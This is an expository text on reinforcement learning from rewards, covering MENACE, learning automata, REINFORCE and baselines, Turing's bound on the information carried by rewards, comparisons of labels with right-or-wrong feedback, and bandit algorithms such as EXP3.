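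Child had the opposite problem when MENACE played a perfect opponent. It lost so often that some boxes, including the opening box, ran out of beads, and it could no longer play. He put more beads in the opening box, which kept the machine going but slowed its learning.

Michie himself improved the scheme by judging each result against the machine's recent scores. He scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and kept an average μ of past scores, giving older scores less weight. The program raised the multiplier to the power of the score minus μ. With a multiplier of 2, a machine that has mostly been losing and has μ = −0.6 multiplies the odds of the choices it made by about 1.52 after a draw. A machine with μ = 0.6 multiplies them by about 0.66, because a draw is worse than its average result. In practice the program updated the average only once every hundred games.

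### What to do after a failure

Meanwhile, mathematicians in the Soviet Union were studying simpler learners whose behaviour they could work out exactly. Baba's *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications* credits M. L. Tsetlin with introducing the subject in 1961. For example, a machine might choose between two levers, A and B. Pulling A succeeds with probability 0.8 and pulling B with probability 0.4, but the machine is not given these probabilities.

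Tsetlin's machine doesn't use probabilities. It has N states in which it pulls lever A and N in which it pulls lever B, arranged in a line. A success moves it one state deeper into its current half. A failure moves it one state towards the middle, or into the other half if it is already at the middle. With N = 1 it changes lever after every failure, and in the long run it pulls A 75% of the time. This share rises to 90% with N = 2 and about 97% with N = 3. Kaelbling (1996) notes in *Learning Automata* that this design comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as N grows.

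V. I. Varshavskii and I. P. Vorontsova found in 1963 that machines with adjustable probabilities could learn too, and later researchers mostly studied this type. Narendra and Thathachar survey the results in *Learning Automata* (1974). They compare such a machine to a student whose unreliable teacher sometimes marks the correct answer wrong, but marks every other answer wrong more often. In their terms, a learner is expedient if it ends up doing better than one that chooses at random, and optimal if it ends up always choosing the best action.

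The most natural rule, called the linear reward-penalty rule or the Bush–Mosteller rule, treats success and failure symmetrically. After a success, the probability of the chosen lever moves a fraction *a* of the way to 1, and after a failure it moves the same fraction of the way to 0. The linear reward-inaction rule makes the same change after a success but leaves the probabilities unchanged after a failure.

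Suppose the machine is already pulling A 95% of the time, and a = 0.1:

| Result | How often | Change in the probability of A, reward-penalty | Change, reward-inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 76% | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| A fails | 19% | −0.095 | 0 |
| B succeeds | 2% | −0.095 | −0.095 |
| B fails | 3% | +0.005 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.016 | +0.002 |

Under reward-penalty, a success has little room to raise a probability that is already high, while a failure removes a tenth of it. The better lever fails on one pull in five, and near certainty those failures outweigh all its successes. In general, if p is the probability of A, the average change is

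a × [0.6(1 − p) − 0.2p],

where 0.6 and 0.2 are the failure rates of B and A. This is zero at p = 0.75. The average of p settles there wherever it starts, a property that Oommen and Thathachar call ergodicity of the mean, and p itself goes on fluctuating. The machine succeeds on 70% of its pulls, compared with 60% for pulling at random and 80% for always pulling A. It is expedient, and more practice will never make it optimal unless A never fails.

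Animals and people sometimes divide their choices in a similar way, roughly in proportion to how often each one is rewarded. Minsky thought that psychologists gave this too much importance, and that it was "certainly not an especially rational strategy". A learner could keep the same running averages and, apart from some exploration, always make the choice with the highest average. Minsky recognised that how much to explore was an open problem in many fields.

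Reward-inaction does not have the pull back towards B. Its average change is

a × p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.4),

which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Researchers first reported that the rule was optimal, but Narendra and Thathachar explain that it is only nearly so, meaning that a small enough step brings it as close to optimal as one likes.

The machine always ends up pulling one lever forever, and this can be the wrong one. B succeeds on 40% of its pulls, and each success makes the machine less likely to try A. If p starts at 0.5 and a is 0.5, there is about an 8% chance that the machine never pulls A. With a = 0.1, that chance falls to a few in a million, although the machine may still try A several times and then settle on B. A smaller step also slows learning. Failures have no effect under this rule, so they cannot move a machine that has settled on B back toward A.

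### The decision as its own label

Widrow and Hoff's ADALINE learned by error correction, so it needed labels. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) found a way to train such a device using only success or failure, and taught it to play blackjack. In each situation the device chose whether to take another card. After the game, the training procedure applied ordinary error correction, using each decision as the correct label if the device had won and the opposite of each decision if it had lost.

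The device started with no knowledge of blackjack or its object, but it came close to the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out. A mathematical model of this kind of learning predicted the speed of learning well, although the model's assumptions did not quite fit blackjack.

Many of the labels were wrong, because a good decision sometimes loses and a bad one sometimes wins. Suppose that standing wins 45% of games in some situation, taking a card wins 35%, and the device does each half the time. Standing then becomes the label in 45% of the games where the device stood and in 65% of those where it took a card. Overall, 55% of the labels are for standing, the better choice. If the device always stood, however, 55% of its labels would be for taking a card. The same pull away from the better action limits reward-penalty.

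The trick also works only with exactly two actions. With more than two, as in the heron example, a punishment does not indicate which other action to use as the label.

Barto called this work an isolated foray, but it had at least one forerunner. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists a 1966 conference paper on "bootstrap learning", the name Widrow also used for the blackjack method.

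In 1985 Barto and P. Anandan combined Widrow's idea with adjustable probabilities, for learners that face many situations. Consider a controller that opens a greenhouse vent (y = 1) or keeps it shut (y = 0). Its inputs xⱼ describe the weather, for instance 1 if the sun is out and 0 if not. It multiplies each input by a weight wⱼ, adds up the products to get a total s, and opens the vent with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of 0 gives a probability of one half, and larger totals bring it closer to 1. After a reward r between 0 and 1, each weight changes by

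α[r(y − p) + λ(1 − r)(1 − y − p)]xⱼ,

in the notation of Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Here α is the step size, and λ, which is at most 1, makes the penalty weaker than the reward.

When r = 1, only the first term remains, and it moves p towards the action taken. When r = 0, only the second term remains, and it moves p towards the opposite action, 1 − y, by a smaller step. Weights whose input is 0 do not change, so feedback on a sunny day without rain changes the sunshine weight but not the rain weight. The controller can then apply what it has learned about sunshine in new weather conditions.

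A small penalty is a good compromise between the two lever-pulling rules. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 and λ = 0.05, the upward and downward pushes on the probability of the better action balance at about 98%, compared with 75% for a full penalty. If early luck leads the learner to the worse action, failures slowly bring it back toward the better one, which cannot happen when λ is zero.

### Climbing the average reward

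Until the late 1980s most of these rules rested on intuition, followed by an analysis of what they did. Ronald Williams, who had also helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks from labels, started from the goal and derived a rule. The goal is the highest possible average reward. Let P(a) be the probability that the learner takes action a, and R(a) the average reward for it. The learner's average reward is

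J = Σ P(a)R(a),

summed over all the actions. Suppose we increase one of the learner's weights, w, very slightly. The probabilities shift, and J changes at the rate

∂J/∂w = Σ R(a) ∂P(a)/∂w.

This rate is the gradient of J with respect to w, and a learner that moves each weight a little in the direction of its gradient raises its average reward. But the sum includes the reward for every action, and the learner receives the reward only for the action it took.

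A piece of school calculus gets round this. The derivative of a logarithm is ∂ln P(a)/∂w = (∂P(a)/∂w)/P(a), so ∂P(a)/∂w equals P(a) × ∂ln P(a)/∂w. Substituting gives

∂J/∂w = Σ P(a) × R(a) × ∂ln P(a)/∂w.

Each action now counts in proportion to its probability, so the sum is the average of R(a) × ∂ln P(a)/∂w over the learner's own choices. The learner can therefore take one action, observe a reward r, and change the weight by α × r × ∂ln P(a)/∂w. Any single change may be in the wrong direction, but on average the changes follow the gradient. Dividing by P(a) makes the step larger for a rare action, which compensates for how seldom the learner takes it.

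One can also subtract a fixed number b from the reward. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and

Σ P(a) × b × ∂ln P(a)/∂w = b × Σ ∂P(a)/∂w = 0.

Subtracting b therefore leaves the average change as it was. The complete rule is

change in w = α × (r − b) × ∂ln P(a)/∂w.

Williams called rules of this form REINFORCE. The baseline b may vary from trial to trial as long as it does not depend on the action just taken. REINFORCE is the prototype of policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to make better-rewarded actions more probable.

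Reward-inaction is a special case. With two actions, y = 1 and y = 0, and p itself as the adjustable parameter, the logarithm of the probability is ln p or ln(1 − p). Its derivative is 1/p in the first case and −1/(1 − p) in the second, which a single expression covers:

(y − p)/(p(1 − p)).

If b is zero and the step size is a × p(1 − p), p changes by a × r × (y − p). After a success, p rises by a(1 − p) if y = 1 and falls by ap if y = 0. After a failure, p stays the same. These are the updates of the reward-inaction rule, so that rule climbs the gradient.

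It also shows the limits of Williams's theorem, which concerns only the average direction of the changes. Reward-inaction moves in the right direction on average at every step, but it can still settle permanently on the wrong action. Williams compares it to a random walk between two traps, where a walk biased towards one can still end in the other. He had no general proof of where REINFORCE ends up, but conjectured that it usually reaches at least a local maximum, a policy that no small change would improve.

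### What the baseline does

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 11 and lever B always gives 10. The learner has one weight, which sets the probability p of choosing A through the same formula as in the greenhouse example, so ∂ln P(a)/∂w is y − p, where y is 1 for A and 0 for B. It starts at p = 0.5. With no baseline, pulling A changes the weight by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the step size, and pulling B changes it by 10 × (−0.5) = −5 times the step size. The average change is 0.25 times the step size, which is in the right direction, but the individual changes are about twenty times larger. For a long time, the weight will depend mostly on which lever the learner happens to pull.

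With a baseline of 10.5, pulling A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and pulling B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average is the same as before, but now every pull moves the weight in the right direction.

The baseline cannot remove all the noise if the rewards are random. Take the levers with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 again, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. At p = 0.5 the average change is 0.1 step sizes. To reduce the noise to the same size, the learner would have to average the changes from about 14 pulls with b = 0, or about 5 with b = 0.6, the average reward.

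A baseline also resolves the dilemma about failures, because it lets the learner respond to them without abandoning a good action. With b = 0.6, a failure counts as −0.6, whereas under reward-inaction it has no effect. At p = 0.95, a failure of A changes the weight by −0.6 × 0.05, or −0.03 step sizes, compared with −0.95 under Barto and Anandan's rule with a full penalty. REINFORCE scales down the effect of a failure as the action becomes more probable, so successes still outweigh failures on average.

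In practice the learner has to estimate the baseline, and a fading average of past rewards works well. Minsky described this kind of average, and Michie had used one as a baseline thirty years earlier. In 1984 Sutton compared several rules on simple two-action problems, and a form of REINFORCE with such a baseline beat all the others. The mean reward does not quite minimise the variance of the weight changes in general. Peter Dayan studied the baseline that does and found that it sped up learning slightly. The baseline can also depend on the situation, so that the learner compares each reward with what it usually gets there. Actor-critic methods develop this idea.

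### More actions and larger networks

REINFORCE works with any number of actions. A program that learns from labels often changes its weights in proportion to ∂ln P(label)/∂w, which makes the correct answer more probable. REINFORCE uses the learner's own action as the label and multiplies the change by r − b. After a reward, this resembles Widrow's trick. After a punishment, the multiplier is negative, so the action becomes less probable and no opposite action is needed.

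In the earlier example of the heron photograph, the program answers "stork" with probability 0.5, "heron" with 0.3 and each of the other eight names with 0.025. Suppose it computes a score for each name and converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. It answers "stork" and receives a reward of 0, against a baseline of 0.3. In multiples of the step size, the score for "stork" then falls by 0.15, the score for "heron" rises by 0.09 and the other eight rise by 0.0075 each. "Heron" gains most only because it was already the most probable of the other names. If "pelican" had been the most probable of them, the same punishment would have raised its score most.

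The actions can also be numbers on a continuous scale. For example, a machine might pick a baking time at random from a bell curve with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. If it tries 48 minutes and the loaf is better than usual, REINFORCE moves the mean towards 48. It also widens the curve, because 48 is more than one standard deviation from the mean. If the good loaf had come at 42 minutes, the curve would have narrowed. The machine therefore learns how much to explore as well as what to do. Williams found that without a baseline, if all rewards are positive, the curve may narrow to almost a single value before the mean has reached a good one, because results near the mean are the most common and each one narrows the curve.

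In a network where every unit behaves randomly, all units receive the same reward. It takes a great many trials to detect whether one unit's output helped, because most of the variation in the reward comes from what the other units did. Williams showed that making only the output units random avoids much of this difficulty. Backpropagation then calculates exactly how each weight affects the log probability of the output, so trial and error is needed only to estimate how the output affects the reward.

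Williams reported that REINFORCE was "generally very slow even when it succeeds". In some tasks, it found solutions only after he chose the reward function carefully, because the more obvious functions had misleading peaks. Barto and Anandan's rule usually worked with those more obvious functions, though it was also slow.

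## How many bits a reward can carry

Learning from rewards is slow partly because each trial gives the learner little information. Turing wrote in 1950 that if the teacher cannot communicate in any other way, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". He gave the example of a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca", who would end up "very sore indeed" if the only way to discover the text were to play Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

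Turing stated the limit "roughly speaking", and his count needs a correction because silence can also carry information. Suppose a pupil reads out a list of 1,024 words and the teacher gives a single reward, at the right word. The pupil has received one reward but has learned which of the 1,024 words is right, which is 10 bits. The exact limit depends on how many times the teacher could have sent a signal and how many different signals, including silence, were possible each time.

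### The limit and its proof

Let K be whatever the pupil has to learn, such as the text of a poem. The pupil acts T times and receives a reward Rₜ after each action. Each reward takes one of m possible values.

The proof also uses conditional entropy and mutual information. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X | Y) and, because it is symmetric in X and Y, also H(Y) − H(Y | X).

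We can now add up what the pupil learns step by step. Its own actions reveal nothing new about K, because it chooses them using only its earlier experience and perhaps some coin tosses. Each reward adds

I(K; Rₜ | past) = H(Rₜ | past) − H(Rₜ | past, K),

where "past" means everything the pupil has done and received so far, including the action that this reward evaluates. The last term is the uncertainty about the reward that would remain for someone who also knew K. It cannot be negative, so the reward adds at most H(Rₜ | past) bits. An event with m possible outcomes has an entropy of at most log₂ m bits, so over T rewards

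information about K ≤ Σ H(Rₜ | past) ≤ T log₂ m.

Thinking about the rewards afterwards cannot increase the total. If the only signals are reward and punishment, m is 2 and the limit is T bits, which is Turing's figure.

The proof assumes that the pupil gets information about K only from the rewards, but in practice it often has other sources. A child may have heard part of the poem before, and a robot with a camera can see what its movements do. The teacher can also convey information by choosing which exercises to set or which pupil to keep. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for choosing which pupil to keep. Someone who trains eight copies of a program and keeps the best one introduces at most log₂ 8, or 3, bits by that choice. They add that this does not limit how much better the chosen copy can be, since one bit is enough to pick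 a perfect program over a poor one.

The limit also sets a minimum length for the designer's message. A machine that works out its designer's aims from a message of k bits can gain at most k bits of information about those aims. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that safe behaviour would require an impractically long message. That conclusion needs a further argument about how much information safe behaviour requires, because the limit gives only the minimum message length for a given amount of information.

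### Four ways to learn "Casabianca"

"Casabianca" has 40 lines and about 240 words. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the child knows 1,024 words and considers every sequence of 240 of them equally likely. Each word then carries 10 bits and the poem carries 2,400. There are 2^2,400 possible texts, a number with 723 digits.

The teacher could instead dictate the poem. One reading conveys all 2,400 bits without any blows, although most children would need to hear it several times to remember it.

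If the teacher answers only "yes" or "no", the child can ask whether the first word is in the first half of the dictionary, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Ten answers identify a word and 2,400 identify the poem. Both answers are equally likely each time, so the child receives about 1,200 blows, and each answer conveys a full bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) explains that, by the same arithmetic, twenty one-bit answers in the parlour game can distinguish 2²⁰ objects, or about a million.

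Now suppose that the child has to recite a complete text and hears only "right" or "wrong". Each "wrong" rules out one text of the 2^2,400, so the child needs about 2^2,399 recitations on average. If the teacher instead judges one guessed word at a time, the child needs an average of 512.5 guesses per word:

| Method | Answers needed on average | Blows on average |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | 0 | 0 |
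| Questions that halve the possibilities | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Guesses at one word at a time | 123,000 | 122,760 |
| Complete recitations | about 2^2,399 | about 2^2,399 |

The limit of one bit per answer applies to all three methods that use "yes" and "no", but only the halving questions reach it. A child who can ask about half the dictionary at once can make both answers equally likely. A learner trained by reward usually cannot do this, because it can ask only by acting, and it can perform only one recitation at a time.

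Real poems are easier than this, because some words are much likelier than others. The best strategy then takes at least H yes-or-no questions on average, where H is the entropy of the answer, and fewer than H + 1. The best questions may involve awkward groups of words, but *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) shows that a player can stay within H + 1 by asking only whether the word comes before a given word in the dictionary or whether it is a given word. Suppose that the word after "burning" is "deck" with probability 0.98, and "boat" or "ship" with probability 0.01 each. Asking "Is it 'deck'?" first takes 1.02 questions on average. A player who can ask only about dictionary order needs 1.99, because ruling out both "boat" and "ship" takes two questions.

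Guessing answers one at a time is much slower than asking halving questions, even when the learner starts with the most likely answer. Massey (1994) proves in *Guessing and Entropy* that it takes at least 2^H/4 + 1 guesses on average when the entropy H is at least 2 bits. For a word with an entropy of 10 bits, the minimum is 257. Each extra bit of uncertainty requires one more halving question but roughly doubles the minimum number of guesses. This is why long secret keys are so hard to find by trying them one at a time.

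Massey also shows that low entropy does not guarantee a short search. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.9998 and 999,999 others share the rest equally. The entropy is less than 0.01 bits, but the average number of guesses is 101. The first guess is nearly always right, but when it is wrong, the search takes about half a million more guesses on average.

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied the worst case. A learner must identify one of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits by proposing one string at a time. A teacher who has not chosen a string in advance can answer "no" as long as more than one possibility remains. Each "no" rules out only the proposed string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 proposals.

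Angluin also describes a much faster method for choosing among N rules that each sort objects into two classes. The learner proposes a rule that sorts each object the way most of the remaining rules do. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher names an object it missorts, which eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so about log₂ N proposals are enough. The method is this fast only if the learner may propose a rule that isn't one of the N and the teacher gives an example with each "no".

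### Turing's "unemotional" channels

Turing's remedy was to give the teacher other ways to communicate, which he called "unemotional" channels. The sense lines of his 1948 P-type machine were channels of this kind. In 1950 he proposed using rewards and punishments to teach a machine to obey orders in a language, perhaps a symbolic one. The teacher would then send orders through the unemotional channels and would need far fewer rewards and punishments.

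Suppose it takes 10,000 rewards and punishments to train a pupil to repeat whatever it hears. Discovering one poem with halving questions takes only 2,400 answers, but discovering five poems of the same length takes 12,000, and the teacher can dictate all five to the trained pupil without further rewards. The limit on how much information a reward can carry still applies, but the pupil now gets the text from dictation.

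Turing also sketched how a machine with built-in logic might act on an order. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. If it has also recorded that everything the teacher says is true, it derives the order itself, and it is designed to carry out any order it has classed as well established. The teacher does not have to use ordinary speech. Turing cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in early childhood, as proof that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Developers of language models now use written corrections in a similar way.

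### What "right" and "wrong" convey

Most learners trained by reward have to guess, so the information they get depends on the pass rate p, the probability that their current policy answers correctly. "Right" conveys −log₂ p bits and "wrong" conveys −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average is the entropy H(p).

Suppose a question has 100,000 possible answers, all equally likely as far as the learner knows, so a guess is right with probability 0.00001. "Right" would convey 16.6 bits, as much as the label (the correct answer itself), but "wrong" conveys only about 0.000014 bits. A trial conveys about 0.00018 bits on average, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the one trial in 100,000 that succeeds. The label conveys about 92,000 times as much as an average trial. With only two possible answers, "wrong" conveys as much as the label because it leaves only one answer.

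| Equally likely answers | Bits in "wrong" | Bits in "right" or in the label | Average bits per right-or-wrong trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 0.0014 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.000014 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |

Information from failures accumulates if the learner remembers its wrong guesses and never repeats one. After 50,000 wrong guesses, it has eliminated half of the 100,000 answers, so those failures together have conveyed exactly one bit.

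A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information on average when the pass rate is one half. The average falls quickly at lower pass rates, to 0.47 bits at 1 in 10, 0.08 at 1 in 100 and 0.011 at 1 in 1,000. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of training, a learner that goes from passing 1 time in 100,000 to passing every time spends about four-fifths of its training below 1 in 10. Teachers can shorten this phase by setting easier tasks first.

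### Why labels never carry less on average

Comparing the two kinds of feedback by crediting a label with −log₂ p bits and a reward with H(p) bits, where p is the pass rate, can be misleading. This comparison makes the label look more informative when p is below one half, often by a large factor, and the reward look more informative when p is above it. At p = 0.9, the label gets 0.15 bits and the reward gets 0.47.

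The reward cannot carry more information than the label here, because anyone who has the label and knows the learner's guess can work out whether the guess was right. The error is in comparing a single outcome with an average. The label conveys 0.15 bits when it confirms the guess, as does the reward "right". The 0.47 bits are an average that includes the rare and surprising "wrong".

For a fair comparison, suppose the program is 90% sure that the bird in a photograph is a heron, considers nine other names equally likely, and is wrong one time in ten. When its guess is right, the reward and the label each convey 0.15 bits. When its guess is wrong, the reward conveys 3.32 bits and the label conveys 6.49, because the label also identifies which of the other nine names is correct. On average the label conveys 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 6.49, or about 0.79 bits, compared with 0.47 for the reward.

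In general,

H(label) = H(p) + (1 − p) × H(label | the guess was wrong).

Dagan and colleagues call a slightly more general form of this equation the Bernoulli chain rule. The second term is the extra information in the label. It shrinks as the learner improves and is zero if there are only two possible answers. A good learner therefore loses little information by receiving rewards instead of labels, but it never gains any.

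This holds when the reward depends only on the label and the guess, so it does not apply to a critic who has no label to give. The comparison concerns the information available, not how a particular learning rule uses it.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small test in which a neural network had to memorise a hidden number. With labels, it took 2 episodes, however many values were possible. With right-or-wrong rewards, it took 19 episodes for 10 possible values, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. Guessing without repeats would take an average of 5.5, 50.5 and 250.5 tries respectively. The network therefore wasted much of the little information it received, partly because it kept no list of failed guesses and, after finding the right answer, still had to learn to give it reliably.

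### What a score adds

A score can carry more information than "right" or "wrong", up to log₂ m bits if it has m possible values. A whole-number mark from 0 to 10 can therefore carry up to 3.46 bits. But a teacher who gives a 7 nine times out of ten conveys at most 0.80 bits per mark on average, however varied the other marks are.

A score with unlimited decimal places can carry any number of bits. A teacher could encode all 2,400 bits of "Casabianca" in a single mark with 723 digits. The child would need to know the code, and the digits would spell out the poem rather than measure how well the child recited it. Scores that evaluate an action have far fewer meaningful digits.

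Scoring an answer by how many of its parts are correct can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find the right one. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) compares two tasks in which a program searches for a string of n binary digits. In Needle, only the fully correct string earns a reward, and any method that relies on the rewards alone needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 attempts on average in the worst case, which is more than half a million for 20 digits. In OneMax, the score is the number of correct digits. The best method for this task needs a number of attempts proportional to n/log n, but it is highly artificial, and most standard evolutionary programs need about n log n attempts.

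When the reply is a score, the information it carries still depends on the question. In the board game Mastermind, a player guesses a hidden row of colours and learns after each guess how many positions were right. Martinsson and Su (2020), in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*, study a version with n positions and n colours. A reply can be any number from 0 to n, so it could carry up to log₂(n + 1) bits. But a player who knows nothing gets about one position right on average, so the first reply carries only about 1.9 bits, whether the row has a thousand positions or a million.

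The player therefore has to use the early replies to design guesses whose replies are harder to predict. Martinsson and Su solved a problem that had been open for almost 40 years by finding the first method that needs only a number of guesses proportional to n, the best possible up to a constant factor. Using all the information in a score can thus be difficult even when the rules are simple.

The child learning "Casabianca" would have the same trouble if the teacher counted the correct words in each recitation. The count could carry up to 7.9 bits, but after a random first recitation it would carry only about 0.86 bits, because the child would probably get no words right.

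The extra information in a score helps only if the learning rule can use it. In the blog post's test, scores did worse than plain verdicts. When the reward measured how close the guess was to the hidden number, the network took 7,004 episodes to learn with 10 possible values, and with 100 or more it still had not succeeded after 10,000 episodes. The post attributes this to the network settling for partial credit, but reports no separate test of that explanation.

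### Unreliable rewards

So far we have assumed that the teacher makes no mistakes. Mistakes can raise the entropy of the rewards by making them less predictable, but they do not make the rewards more informative. The proof subtracts the entropy due to mistakes with the term H(Rₜ | past, K).

Suppose the teacher gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The answer to a halving question is still equally likely to be yes or no, so its entropy is still one bit, but 0.47 bits of that come from the teacher's mistakes, leaving only 0.53 bits of information about the poem. The child therefore needs at least 4,520 questions instead of 2,400.

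Mistakes do more damage when the pass rate is low. If the teacher is wrong only 1% of the time on the earlier question with 100,000 possible answers, about 999 of every 1,000 rewards go to wrong answers. The average information falls from 0.00018 to 0.000065 bits per trial.

Feedback can therefore have high entropy and still be uninformative. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people give feedback by choosing the better of two options. If they choose each option half the time, the options may be about equally good, or the people may not be paying attention. Their choices have maximum entropy in both cases, but inattentive choices reveal almost nothing about which option is better. Labels can have the same defect. A label that records a fair die roll carries 2.58 bits, but none of them help predict the next roll.

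In the extreme case, a coin toss decides every reward. Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, yet they sometimes make language models better at arithmetic. The team trained saved versions of the open model OLMo 2 on short word problems. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs with random rewards. Four of those runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. But across twelve versions from the same stage of the model's development, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

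These gains do not break Turing's limit, because the model had other sources of information. It had already learned a good deal of arithmetic, and the training problems came with instructions to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In another test, the team replaced the problems with random text. One version's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the instructions were kept, but never exceeded 23% without them. Random changes can apparently make a model use abilities it already has, so an improvement after training does not show that the rewards taught it anything about the right answers.

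### How much the reward depends on the policy

A learner also needs to know whether a better reward came from a better policy or from luck. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measure how well rewards distinguish one policy from another. They pick the parameters Θ of a policy at random, run the policy for an episode, and record the total reward R. Policy information capacity, or PIC, is

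I(R; Θ) = H(R) − H(R | Θ).

Policy information capacity (PIC) is high if different policies earn different rewards and each policy earns roughly the same reward every time. It is zero if every policy in the sample earns nothing or if rewards depend only on chance. PIC measures information about which policy earned the reward, whereas Turing's limit concerns information about what the teacher wants.

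A variant called policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) replaces the total reward with a yes-or-no event, "this episode was optimal". An episode with the highest possible reward, r_max, always counts as optimal. An episode with a lower reward r counts as optimal with probability e^((r − r_max)/η), where η controls how quickly the probability falls. The team chose the η that gave the largest POIC for each task. Since the event has only two outcomes, POIC cannot exceed one bit.

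The team estimates either quantity by running many untrained random policies for many episodes each. In a toy task, a policy had to make one, two or three correct choices in a row to earn a reward. PIC fell from 0.087 to 0.064 and then 0.050 as the number of required choices rose. These values use natural logarithms and equal about 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07 bits.

The team then examined twelve standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated figure walk. For each task, it sampled 56,000 policies and ran each for 1,000 episodes. It compared the results with the average scores that a range of reinforcement learning methods achieved on the same tasks. POIC had a correlation of 0.807 with these scores, compared with 0.372 for the variance of the rewards and −0.349 for their entropy. PIC correlated less strongly than POIC, and matched the results of random search better than those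 of learning methods.

It makes sense that plain entropy failed, because it counts luck as information. The result for POIC is promising but imprecise. With only twelve tasks and a measured correlation of 0.8, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The measurement required no training, but it took 56 million episodes per task. Furuta and colleagues found a more practical use when they compared 16 reward functions for two target-reaching tasks. Both PIC and POIC tended to be higher for the functions that a standard learning method could learn from more easily.

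Both measures depend on which policies the experimenter samples. On the longest version of the toy task, learning was faster when it started from policies with high POIC, and it sped up whenever it reached such policies. A measurement made before training can therefore miss later difficulties, or make a task look harder than it will be after the learner's first successes.

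## What right-or-wrong feedback costs compared with seeing the answer

On average, a right-or-wrong reply never conveys more bits than the correct label, but the number of bits does not determine how many extra mistakes a learner will make if it gets only right-or-wrong replies. Learning theorists have measured those extra mistakes directly by proving how well any learner can do with each kind of feedback.

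The simplest setting is a repeated choice. For example, a website shows one of K adverts to each of T visitors, and gets a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. It doesn't learn whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the others. This is called bandit feedback, after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. With full feedback, the learner sees the reward of every action after each round. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an investor who puts everything into one stock each day but can see in the evening how all the others did.

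In this theory, the rewards can come from any source, even an adversary who knows the learner's method and fixes every reward in advance, each between 0 and 1. Since the adversary could make every reward zero, no method can guarantee a good total. Theorists therefore measure regret, which is the total reward from always taking the best single action minus the learner's total.

A learner has to choose partly at random to keep its regret low. If it has two actions and follows a fixed rule, the adversary can work out each choice beforehand and set the reward for that action to 0 and for the other to 1. The learner then earns nothing in T rounds, while choosing one of the two actions every time would have earned at least T/2.

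### Exponential weights

With full feedback, a good method is to give every action a weight and adjust the weights after each round:

1. Start every action with a weight of 1.
2. Choose each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, multiply the weight of every action by e^(ηx), where x is the reward of that action and η is a small step size.

Michie's noughts-and-crosses program also multiplied odds after a good result, but only for the moves it had made, while exponential weights updates every action, including those it did not choose.

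Suppose there are 1,000 adverts and a million visitors, and each visitor reports every advert they would have clicked on. A suitable step size is about 0.0074, so each potential click raises an advert's weight by about 0.75%. An advert with 1,000 more potential clicks than another has about 1,700 times its weight.

### EXP3

The website cannot use this method as it stands, because it sees only one of the 1,000 rewards. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, solved the problem by filling in the missing rewards with estimates. Their algorithm, EXP3, works like this:

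1. Start every action with a weight of 1.
2. Calculate each action's share of the total weight. The probability of choosing it is (1 − γ) times that share, plus γ/K. In other words, the learner follows the weights most of the time and picks evenly at random in a fraction γ of the rounds.
3. Choose an action and observe its reward x.
4. Estimate the reward of the chosen action as x/p, where p is the probability it had of being chosen. Estimate the reward of every other action as 0.
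5. Multiply each weight by e raised to the power of γ/K times the estimate.

With four actions and γ = 0.2, each action starts with a probability of 0.25. If the learner picks the third and earns a reward of 1, the estimated reward is 1/0.25 = 4 and that action's weight becomes e^0.2, or about 1.22. The probability of the third action rises to 0.28, and the others fall to 0.24 each.

Estimating a reward as zero just because the learner did not look seems like a mistake, but dividing by p makes up for it. An action with reward x gets the estimate x/p with probability p and 0 the rest of the time, so its average estimate is

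p × (x/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = x.

The estimate is therefore unbiased, or right on average. If an advert would earn a click and has a 1% chance of appearing, its estimate is 100 when it appears and 0 when it doesn't, which averages to 1. REINFORCE also divides by the probability of the action for the same reason.

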